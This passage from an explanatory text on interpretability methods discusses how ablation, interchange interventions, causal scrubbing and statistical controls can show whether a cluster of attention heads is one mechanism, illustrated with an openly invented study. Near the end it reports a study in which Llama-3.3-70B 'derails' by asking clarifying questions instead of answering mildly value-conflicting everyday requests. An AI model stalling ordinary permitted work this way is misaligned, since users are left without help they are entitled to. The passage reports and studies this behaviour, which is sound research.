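The set of A and B gets a perfect score on all three criteria. On its own, the set produces the full margin of 3.5. In both the set and the full model, removing A reduces the margin to 1.5, removing B reduces it to 2, and removing both reduces it to 0. Both components contribute, yet they are separate mechanisms that happen to favour the same answer. Their interaction is zero, and the set still passes because none of the criteria requires an interaction.

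The union of a circuit for names and a circuit for copying digits would also pass if the measured outcome were the average margin over a dataset that mixes the two tasks. In general, a set passes all three tests if it contains every component that affects the measured outcome and no others, however those components are organised.

### Generality and selectivity

Mueller and colleagues add two criteria that extend beyond the original task. A set has generality if it explains the behaviour on a wide range of inputs, including inputs unlike those used to find it. It has selectivity if it explains that behaviour and as little else as possible. They report that researchers seldom measure either. Generality requires carefully chosen new examples, and researchers tend to assume that a small, faithful set will also be selective.

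The set of A and B shows that this assumption can fail. It has only two members and is perfectly faithful, but removing B would change the model's predictions wherever a word has just occurred. However, a set with poor selectivity can still be one mechanism. Head 10.2, one of the eight backup name movers, also helps to complete web addresses, so ablating the eight heads would harm this unrelated behaviour even if they were one mechanism for names.

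Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so they predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model's average margin in favor of the correct name fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

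This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. Their account of the circuit also doesn't fully explain the result. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which couldn't happen in the original prompts.

Circuits found automatically may not be good enough for a useful test of generality. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits found this way in GPT-2 on several versions of the task, including sentences with three people and passive sentences. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. Their faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42, on a measure usually scaled so that the full model scores 1. The circuits did poorly even on the version used to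 find them, so their failures on other versions are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would generalise.

### Matching a set to a variable in an algorithm

A stronger test starts with an explicit account of what the components compute. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks. The researcher writes an algorithm and pairs each of its variables with a set of components. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, changing a variable should have the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

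The usual change is an interchange intervention, which patches activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). It differs from ordinary patching in that the algorithm predicts the answer in advance.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a simple algorithm for indirect-object identification:

1. Determine whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names.
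2. Answer with the other name.

Suppose the base is the usual sentence about Mary and John, which repeats the second name, and the source is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", which repeats the first. If a set of components carries the result of step 1, replacing its activations with those from the source should make the model treat the first name in the base sentence as the repeated one and answer "John".

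| What the set carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Mary |
| Whether the first or second name is repeated | John |
| The finished answer | Tom |

This result is hard to explain unless the set carries something like the variable in step 1, because "John" is the wrong answer to the base sentence and doesn't appear in the source. General damage to the model would at most make "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The entire residual stream after a layer is a perfect mediator by the measures of mediation analysis, but it fails this test because patching it makes the model answer "Tom".

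The S-inhibition heads do well on this test. In the formula Wang and colleagues fitted to their patching results, reversing the position signal and replacing the repeated name with an unrelated one gives a margin of about −2.31. The model therefore scores "John" higher, as the algorithm predicts.

To score a set over many pairs of inputs, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

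$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b_i, s_i) = \text{algorithm}(b_i, s_i)\big].$$

Here $b_i$ is the base, $s_i$ is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. This measures what Mueller and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness. The score needs a suitable baseline. If both orders of names are equally common, the source and base agree on step 1 half the time. The algorithm predicts no change in those cases, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50%.

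Swaps can also test how several sets of components work together. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They hand-built a small network to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for comparing each pair. An experimenter can take the first pair's comparison from one source and the second pair's from another, then check that the network combines them correctly. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and the network agreed with the algorithm on all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

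This comes closer than faithfulness to testing whether components work together, because it checks what each set passes on and how a later part uses it. But it treats each set as a unit, so a successful swap of all four S-inhibition heads doesn't show whether all four are needed to carry the position of the repeated name. The experimenter still has to check each set for members that contribute nothing.

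### Mediation and ablation as simple cases

Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction. The algorithm is a chain of three variables, from the input to the mediator to the output, with no direct connection from the input to the output. The output then depends only on the mediator's value $m$, so $Y(x, m) = g(m)$ for some function $g$, and

$$Y(x, M(x')) = g(M(x')) = Y(x', M(x')).$$

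The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, which means that the components carry the whole effect of the input change.

This algorithm places very weak constraints on the network. The mediator's values are whatever activations the components have, and $g$ is whatever the rest of the network does with them, so every whole layer fits the chain. The two-step algorithm for names is stricter because its middle variable can only be "first" or "second", and every source with the same value should have the same effect.

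Geiger and colleagues use a different diagram for ablation, in which the input and an on/off switch both lead to the output. The switch indicates only whether the experimenter has ablated the components, so an ablation can show that a behaviour depends on those components without showing what their activations represent.

### Searching for a variable inside an activation

Sets of whole heads often carry more than one variable. The S-inhibition heads, for example, carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that carries only the variable being tested. It uses the usual subspace patch with projection matrix $P = QQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The researcher chooses the number of columns, and an optimiser adjusts their directions to make the network's answers after each swap match the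 algorithm's as closely as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

Researchers can use DAS without knowing in advance where the network represents a variable, because the optimiser needs only examples of what the algorithm predicts. But the search can also succeed by using directions that the network doesn't normally use to carry the variable, which is the concern in the debate over subspace illusions.

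### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which differences between inputs don't matter. The experimenter replaces activations throughout the network with activations from randomly chosen inputs. For a component in the proposed circuit, the replacement must come from an input for which the component's variable has the same value. Components outside the circuit can take activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still do the task.

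For the S-inhibition heads, this would mean using activations from any sentence that repeats the name in the same position. Kissane and colleagues did something similar when they used activations from prompts that kept the repeated name on the same side of "and".

As Geiger and colleagues point out, scrubbing never changes a variable in the algorithm, so it doesn't check that a new value leads to the predicted new answer. It also favors overly detailed hypotheses. If a hypothesis distinguishes every sentence from every other, each activation can only be replaced with itself, so the hypothesis can't fail. An interchange intervention adds a test of whether changing the variable changes the answer as predicted.

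### Several explanations for one network

Passing these tests doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, and could interpret each one as a sequence of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

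They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might fit. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. So even the interchange test couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This might also limit the number of explanations for language models, which perform many tasks with the same parts.

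These counts probably overstate how many explanations really compete. A subnetwork counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers by itself, so the 85 circuits passed a test of faithfulness but not necessarily of completeness. And if one layer passes a value to the next, a researcher can correctly locate the same variable in both. Two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are harder to dismiss. The networks were also tiny, but as Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

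Having several explanations matters when deciding whether eleven heads are one mechanism, because another explanation might split the same heads between two mechanisms or include other heads. It may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, since more than one explanation may work.

### Alignment maps that fit too easily

DAS searches only for linear directions, but some features may be encoded non-linearly, so a researcher could allow a more flexible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to almost any network that does the task.

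The proof assumes, among other things, that in each layer every input produces a different activation and every possible answer can result from some activation. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then recover the entire input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

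In practice, a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm to a model that can't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the two-step algorithm for names on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map achieved a nearly perfect fit at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

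The best reply is that such maps overfit. The non-linear map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A researcher should therefore test on new names and sentence forms, and run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds there, a high score on the trained network means little.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the rules are loose enough. One possible response is to allow only some parts of the system, such as "natural" ones, to carry a variable. Attention heads are reasonable candidates because they belong to the trained network, and an experimenter who patches whole heads doesn't have to fit a map.

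Requiring a linear map isn't enough to prevent spurious matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model that chooses between "is" and "are" correctly, with one added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing reads this neuron. Suppose that it is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and that another coordinate, which controls the verb, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Patching from "the woman" to "the man" along the direction halfway between the two coordinates gives

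$$(-2, -1) \;\to\; (0, 1),$$

and the model switches from "is" to "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although it has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

Checking ordinary sentences would expose this example, since the model never writes "the woman are", but not an algorithm that gives the right answers through steps the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found spurious features of this kind in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence when the researcher can also trace which components write the signal and which read it.

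### How the replacement value affects the scores

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality depend on what the experimenter substitutes for an ablated component. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve its grammar.

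Every one of the original sentences repeats a name, so a duplicate-token head's output averaged over them would still have signaled a repetition. A circuit that left out these heads could then have seemed faithful because their average outputs would still have supplied part of the answer.

The replacement value affects which components seem to matter, so a faithfulness score of 87% depends on both which heads were kept and how the others were removed. If a set passes with several reasonable replacement values, the result is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

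### Neurons for language and reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested much larger sets in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they used pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and selected the top 0.1%.

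They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompts and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the neurons came from a task in the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from a different domain.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
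| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues report similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the replacement value. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the pattern. In GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks, the important neurons distinguished language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

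The neurons are selective, and their effects generalise to other tasks in the same domain, which is strong evidence of specialisation. Some of that generalisation may come from overlap between nearly identical tasks, since the set includes arithmetic problems in several formats.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that each domain has one mechanism. Even within a domain, the important neurons for two tasks overlapped by only 12.9% on average, so, for example, no single set does all the formal reasoning. The experiments also don't show whether the selected neurons can do a task without the others, how they affect one another, or what variables they carry. A domain's neurons could belong to many small mechanisms that are useful for similar problems. Someone could test for one mechanism by stating an algorithm, such as the steps of carrying in addition, and swapping the activations that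 are supposed to carry its variables.

### A "synergistic core" of heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) selected components by how they vary together instead of by task. They recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model wrote 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information was available only from both together (synergy) and how much was available from either one alone (redundancy). They ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In one model they ranked experts, which are larger blocks that the model switches on as needed.

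The most synergistic components were mostly in the middle layers. In all four models tested, ablating components in order of synergy changed the output more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads also harmed performance on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads harmed performance least.

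Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half outperformed updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and updating the most redundant half by about 5. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Each condition had only five runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

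The results show that the ranking identifies influential heads, but not that the heads form one mechanism. "Synergy" here describes correlations in the sizes of heads' outputs, whereas testing for an interaction means comparing the effects of interventions. Two heads could have high synergy even if the damage from ablating both exactly equaled the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't compare joint effects with summed individual effects.

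This experiment provides less evidence of specialisation than Han and colleagues' study. A quarter of a model's heads probably contribute to many behaviours, and one mathematics benchmark can't show whether performance falls more on mathematics than on other tasks. Depth could also explain part of the result, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may matter more, while the random heads come from the whole model. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test this.

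## Designing an experiment that tells a mechanism from a grouping

Passing one test is weak evidence for a mechanism, because several different arrangements of components can pass it. A good experiment starts with a list of those arrangements and the results expected from each.

The following study and its numbers are invented. A language model with 144 attention heads completes the prompt "The red box holds a key and the blue box holds a coin. To get the key, open the box that is" with "red". Its logit margin, the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", averages 4. Researchers notice that heads A, B, C and D are active on the same prompts and propose that the four form one mechanism, which signals to later layers whether the first or the second statement holds the answer.

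### Five hypotheses about four heads

- **Arbitrary grouping.** The heads respond to similar words but don't affect this answer. The rest of the network produces the whole margin.
- **Independent contributors.** Each head copies "red" to the output by its own route and adds 1 to the margin.
- **Serial chain.** A passes the signal "first" to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it to D, which sends it to later layers.
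- **Interchangeable copies.** Every head carries "first", and a later component follows the majority of the heads that are working, so any one of them is enough.
- **One variable spread over all four.** Each head supplies a quarter of the signal for "first", and a later component reads the total.

Independent contributors all matter, but they don't work together, so they are only a grouping, just like four heads with no effect. The chain, the copies and the spread variable would each make the cluster one mechanism.

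The researchers use interchange interventions to test what the heads carry. The source prompt is "The green box holds a ring and the white box holds a stamp. To get the stamp, open the box that is". Its answer, "white", comes from the second statement. If the heads carry "first" or "second", swapping in their activations from the source prompt should make the model answer "blue". If they carry the answer itself, the swap should raise the score of "white".

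| Hypothesis | Loss from ablating one head | Loss from ablating all four | Gain from restoring one of four ablated heads | Loss from ablating one head after another is gone | Margin after swapping one | Margin after swapping two | Margin after swapping all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary grouping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent contributors | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
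| Serial chain | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Interchangeable copies | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| One spread variable | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

### What each test cannot separate

Ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish an arbitrary grouping from interchangeable copies, since neither would show a loss, and restoring one head can't distinguish an arbitrary grouping from a chain. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither corrupting nor restoring components alone can find every member of a circuit in which some steps need all their inputs and others need only one.

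Once one head has been ablated, ablating a second has no further effect in the grouping, the chain or the copies. With four copies, two still remain after both ablations, so the researcher can detect the redundancy only by ablating three heads and then the fourth.

Geneticists interpret double mutants in a similar way. In *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps*, a double mutation that does less harm than expected suggests that the two genes share a pathway, as in the chain. A double mutation that does more harm than expected suggests parallel pathways that can replace each other, although the genes may also share a pathway.

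Ablation cannot distinguish heads that contribute independently from a single variable spread across the heads. In both cases, the predicted margin equals the number of working heads, for all 16 combinations of working and ablated heads. Swapping distinguishes them because it replaces a head's information instead of deleting it. If a head that copied "red" now copies "white", the swap lowers the margin by 1. If a head that supplied a quarter of "first" now supplies a quarter of "second", the swap lowers the margin by 2.

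In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. They treated removal and replacement as separate requirements because an ablation that removes the response may only have disrupted the model, while a replacement can change the response even if other components would have preserved it after an ablation.

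Swapping all four heads identifies the variable but not how the heads are organised, since the chain, the copies and the spread variable all give −4. Swapping one head distinguishes these three. In this idealised table, the two swaps together separate all five hypotheses, but real heads differ in strength and a margin of 2 may be hard to tell from 3, so the ablations are a useful check.

The last row of the table would also fit an arrangement in which each head carries "first" to a different later component and no component reads the total. The researchers would need path patching to find out whether the four signals reach the same component.

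### Finding the cluster and testing it on different data

The researchers use 200 of their 400 prompt pairs to choose the heads and keep the other 200 for the tests, because the heads that rank highest on one sample do so partly by chance. If they also need to choose how many heads to include, they can divide the data into three sets. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, scores 1,152 heads on one set of examples, chooses the number of heads on another, and tests the chosen heads once on the rest.

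*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives a small worked example in GPT-2 small. Huang chose five heads using 100 examples of copying a repeated word sequence and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets reached 0.412. But the evidence that the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

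Researchers should also check that their code changes what they think it changes. Huang found a program that zeroed part of an attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution. Its results barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

### Random sets that match in size, depth and damage

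Ablation does more damage in some layers than in others, so a control set should contain the same number of heads, from the same layers, as the set being tested. When Li and colleagues ablated eight heads chosen using only strings of symbols, accuracy on questions about ordinary sentences fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) adds the effect of ablating every head in those layers as an upper bound. *ObserverBench* (2026) pairs each chosen head with a control from the same layer whose output has a similar size.

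Even a large loss compared with such controls shows only that the heads matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared published circuits with random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). For two circuits in GPT-2 small, patching activations from corrupted prompts into the circuit did more damage than patching them into the whole model. They conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

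The researchers therefore also need control sets that do as much damage as the cluster, like the matched wrong sets that Gong and colleagues used to test their backup heads. These controls help to interpret the swaps, but not the damage, since the researchers chose them to match it. If swapping any four equally important heads made the model answer "blue", the result would not be specific to A, B, C and D.

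### Replacement values and outcome scales

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including ablation values, metrics and thresholds. About half produced a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers carry the behaviour and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen statements disagreed 73.2% of the time, and 59.4% of the time even with the metric fixed. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in late ones.

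Mahale searched for a new circuit with every combination, which is harder than testing one fixed set. Still, a researcher who tries several settings and reports the best can probably support almost any conclusion. It is safer to choose a few replacement values and metrics beforehand and report all the results.

The choice of outcome can change which row of the prediction table a result matches. Suppose the four heads contribute independently, each adding 1 to a margin of 4 on every prompt. Ablating one head leaves a margin of 3, so the model still gives the right answer every time, while ablating all four leaves it guessing. Measured by accuracy, the heads look like interchangeable copies. Accuracy also has a floor and a ceiling. Huang's model scored 99.5% on copying, where smaller losses of confidence may not show, and 0% on arithmetic, where accuracy couldn't fall further.

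There may be no single scale on which every pair of unrelated components looks independent. For example, in the yeast experiments in *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk*, deleting one gene usually added a fixed amount to the level of a marker protein, while deleting another usually raised that level by 50%.

### Setting thresholds and counting the tests

The researchers write down the prediction table and their thresholds before looking at the second half of the data. If the margin falls below −3 after they swap all four heads, they will conclude that the heads carry "first" or "second". If it stays above −1, they will reject that idea, and anything in between will count as undecided. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim that misses it. Li and colleagues wanted their heads to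 account for at least 85% of an effect under ablation. For one ordering of the symbols, even 12 heads reached only 65.5%, which they report as a failure.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sorts its predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention failed a validity check, so a broken experiment does not count for or against a hypothesis.

The researchers must also allow for the number of sets they try. A model with 144 heads has about 17 million sets of four, and some will look like a mechanism by chance. If the researchers search using only the discovery half and test a single set on the other half, that test needs no correction for the search. But if they test all 15 non-empty subsets of the four heads and report any that pass, the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues also use, lowers the significance threshold from 0.05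 to 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. For ten heads, the threshold would be about 0.00005, and a comparison with random sets would need more than 20,000 sets to produce a p-value that low.

Another option is to estimate how many false positives to expect. Shreyas and colleagues tested about 500 neurons per medical model at a threshold that an irrelevant neuron passes 2.3% of the time. On average, up to 12 irrelevant neurons could therefore pass, which is 18% of the 66 they kept in MedGemma.

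### The invented results

| Test on the second half of the data | Independent contributors | One spread variable | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss from ablating one head | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Loss from ablating all four | 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Mean gain from restoring one | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean loss from ablating one after another is gone | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Margin after swapping one | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
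| Margin after swapping two | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Margin after swapping all | 0 | −4 | −3.5 |

The ablations rule out the arbitrary grouping, the chain and the copies. The swaps favour the spread variable over independent contributors. After the full swap, the model answers "blue" on 94% of prompts and "white" on 1%.

None of 1,000 random sets from the same layers causes a loss of 3.7. A search through 50,000 sets finds 20 that do about as much damage as the cluster, but swapping them never takes the margin below −0.8. The joint loss is 4.1 when the replacement values are zeros and 3.5 when they are activations from prompts that don't mention the key, so it doesn't depend much on the choice of replacement. When the researchers use path patching to swap only what one later head receives from the four, the margin falls to −3.1, so most of the signal converges on that head.

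This is good evidence for one mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism splits. On a single margin, the heads can differ only in how much they contribute, so the researchers need to test another behaviour, such as completing "The item in the red box is the" with "key". If heads A and B controlled one behaviour and heads C and D controlled the other, the cluster would be decomposable. In the invented results, swapping A and B produces 58% of the full effect on one behaviour and 56% on the other, so this test shows no split.

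Such a null result is evidence against a split only if the test could have detected one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a check of this kind for swaps, using pairs of prompts with different answers. The swaps never succeeded in early layers, where they should fail, and worked best at a later layer. The box researchers could check their test by running it on heads that other experiments have already split.

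### Exchanged halves in a real study

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied several of these safeguards to a direction in Llama-3.3-70B. It used 100 everyday requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, for example by asking for the wrong tone. The model "derailed" on 42 of them, meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering.

Jalal-Kamali took half the requests and subtracted the average layer-40 activation of those that did not derail from the average of those that did. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream at every layer reduced derails in the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

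| Half tested | Derails before | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| The other half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Because each request appears in every condition, Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's test, which considers only the requests whose outcome changed. In one half, 14 requests stopped derailing and 2 started (p = 0.004). In the other, 18 stopped and none started (p = 0.000008). The directions fitted to the two halves were much the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

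The random direction is a fairly weak control. It has the same length as the fitted one, but an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction in 8,192 dimensions, so removing it disturbs the model less. Removing the fitted direction changed every response, while removing the random one left 8 of 50 and 6 of 50 unchanged. A direction for some unrelated behaviour, matched for how much it changes the text, would be a stricter control. Jalal-Kamali also chose layer 40 after seeing how well a probe could read the behaviour across all 100 requests, so the choice wasn't fully independent of the test data.

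Jalal-Kamali always added or removed the whole direction and measured one behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test whether the direction is decomposable. The direction could combine a signal that the request is ambiguous with a signal that the model is reluctant to comply. Ambiguity probably plays some part, since a probe on a much smaller model that never derailed could still predict the larger model's derails with 72% balanced accuracy. A researcher could fit one direction to requests that are ambiguous but harmless and another to requests that are clear but unkind, then test whether removing each direction affects only its own kind of request.

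### How many forward runs it takes

| Combinations to run for each prompt | 4 components | 10 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all, each alone, and all but each | 10 | 22 | 202 |
| None, each alone, and every pair | 11 | 56 | 5,051 |
| Every subset ablated | 16 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Each component normal, ablated or swapped | 81 | 59,049 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

With four components, running all 81 combinations on 200 pairs takes only 16,400 runs, including one extra run per pair to record the source activations. The controls take more, since ablating 1,000 random sets on 200 prompts requires 200,000 runs. Huang avoided these runs by averaging effects already measured for single heads, but measuring a joint effect requires new runs for every set.

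Testing every subset of 100 components would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, even at a million runs per second. The researcher can start with the 202 runs in the top row to find components that matter alone or only when the rest are working. Alternatively, the researcher can divide the components into ten groups, run all 1,024 combinations of groups, and then examine the components within the groups that matter, although opposite effects within a group could cancel out.

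Aghilar and colleagues recommend sampling interactions with "diamonds". For a pair of components, they put all the others in a random background state and measure four cases: neither of the pair working, each one alone, and both. Using the same replacement activations in all four cases usually makes the comparison less noisy. Twenty backgrounds for each of the 4,950 pairs would still take 396,000 runs per prompt, so the researcher would have to sample pairs too.

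If a sample misses the background in which a component adds least, the researcher will overestimate the component's unique contribution. The component can then seem irreplaceable only because the researcher never tested it alongside its backup.

### What each result allows a researcher to claim

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a probe can read the information), an effect of intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. The wording of a claim should be no stronger than the tests support.

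| Pattern of results | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Joint ablation does no more than matched random sets | "We found no evidence that these heads affect the task." |
| Joint ablation does more, but swaps don't produce the predicted answer | "These heads contribute to the task. We have not shown that they work together." |
| Swapping all gives the predicted answer, and so does swapping any one | "The heads pass this variable along in series." |
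| Swapping all gives the predicted answer, and any one working head is enough | "The heads carry interchangeable copies of this variable." |
| Swapping all gives the predicted answer, each head has a partial effect, and one component reads them all | "The heads jointly carry this variable." |
| One part controls one behaviour and another part controls another | "The cluster is decomposable into these parts." |
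| The cluster passes as one mechanism, and no tested part can be controlled separately | "The cluster is atomic at this resolution." |
| Results fall between the thresholds or change with the replacement value | "The tests do not decide between these hypotheses." |

Researchers who call a mechanism "atomic at this resolution" need to specify the resolution. In the invented study, they could write that the four heads act as one unit when whole heads are ablated or swapped, on sentences about two boxes and for two kinds of question. That statement would still be true if someone later patched directions inside the heads and found separate signals for the key and the coin, but an unqualified claim that the cluster is atomic would be false.
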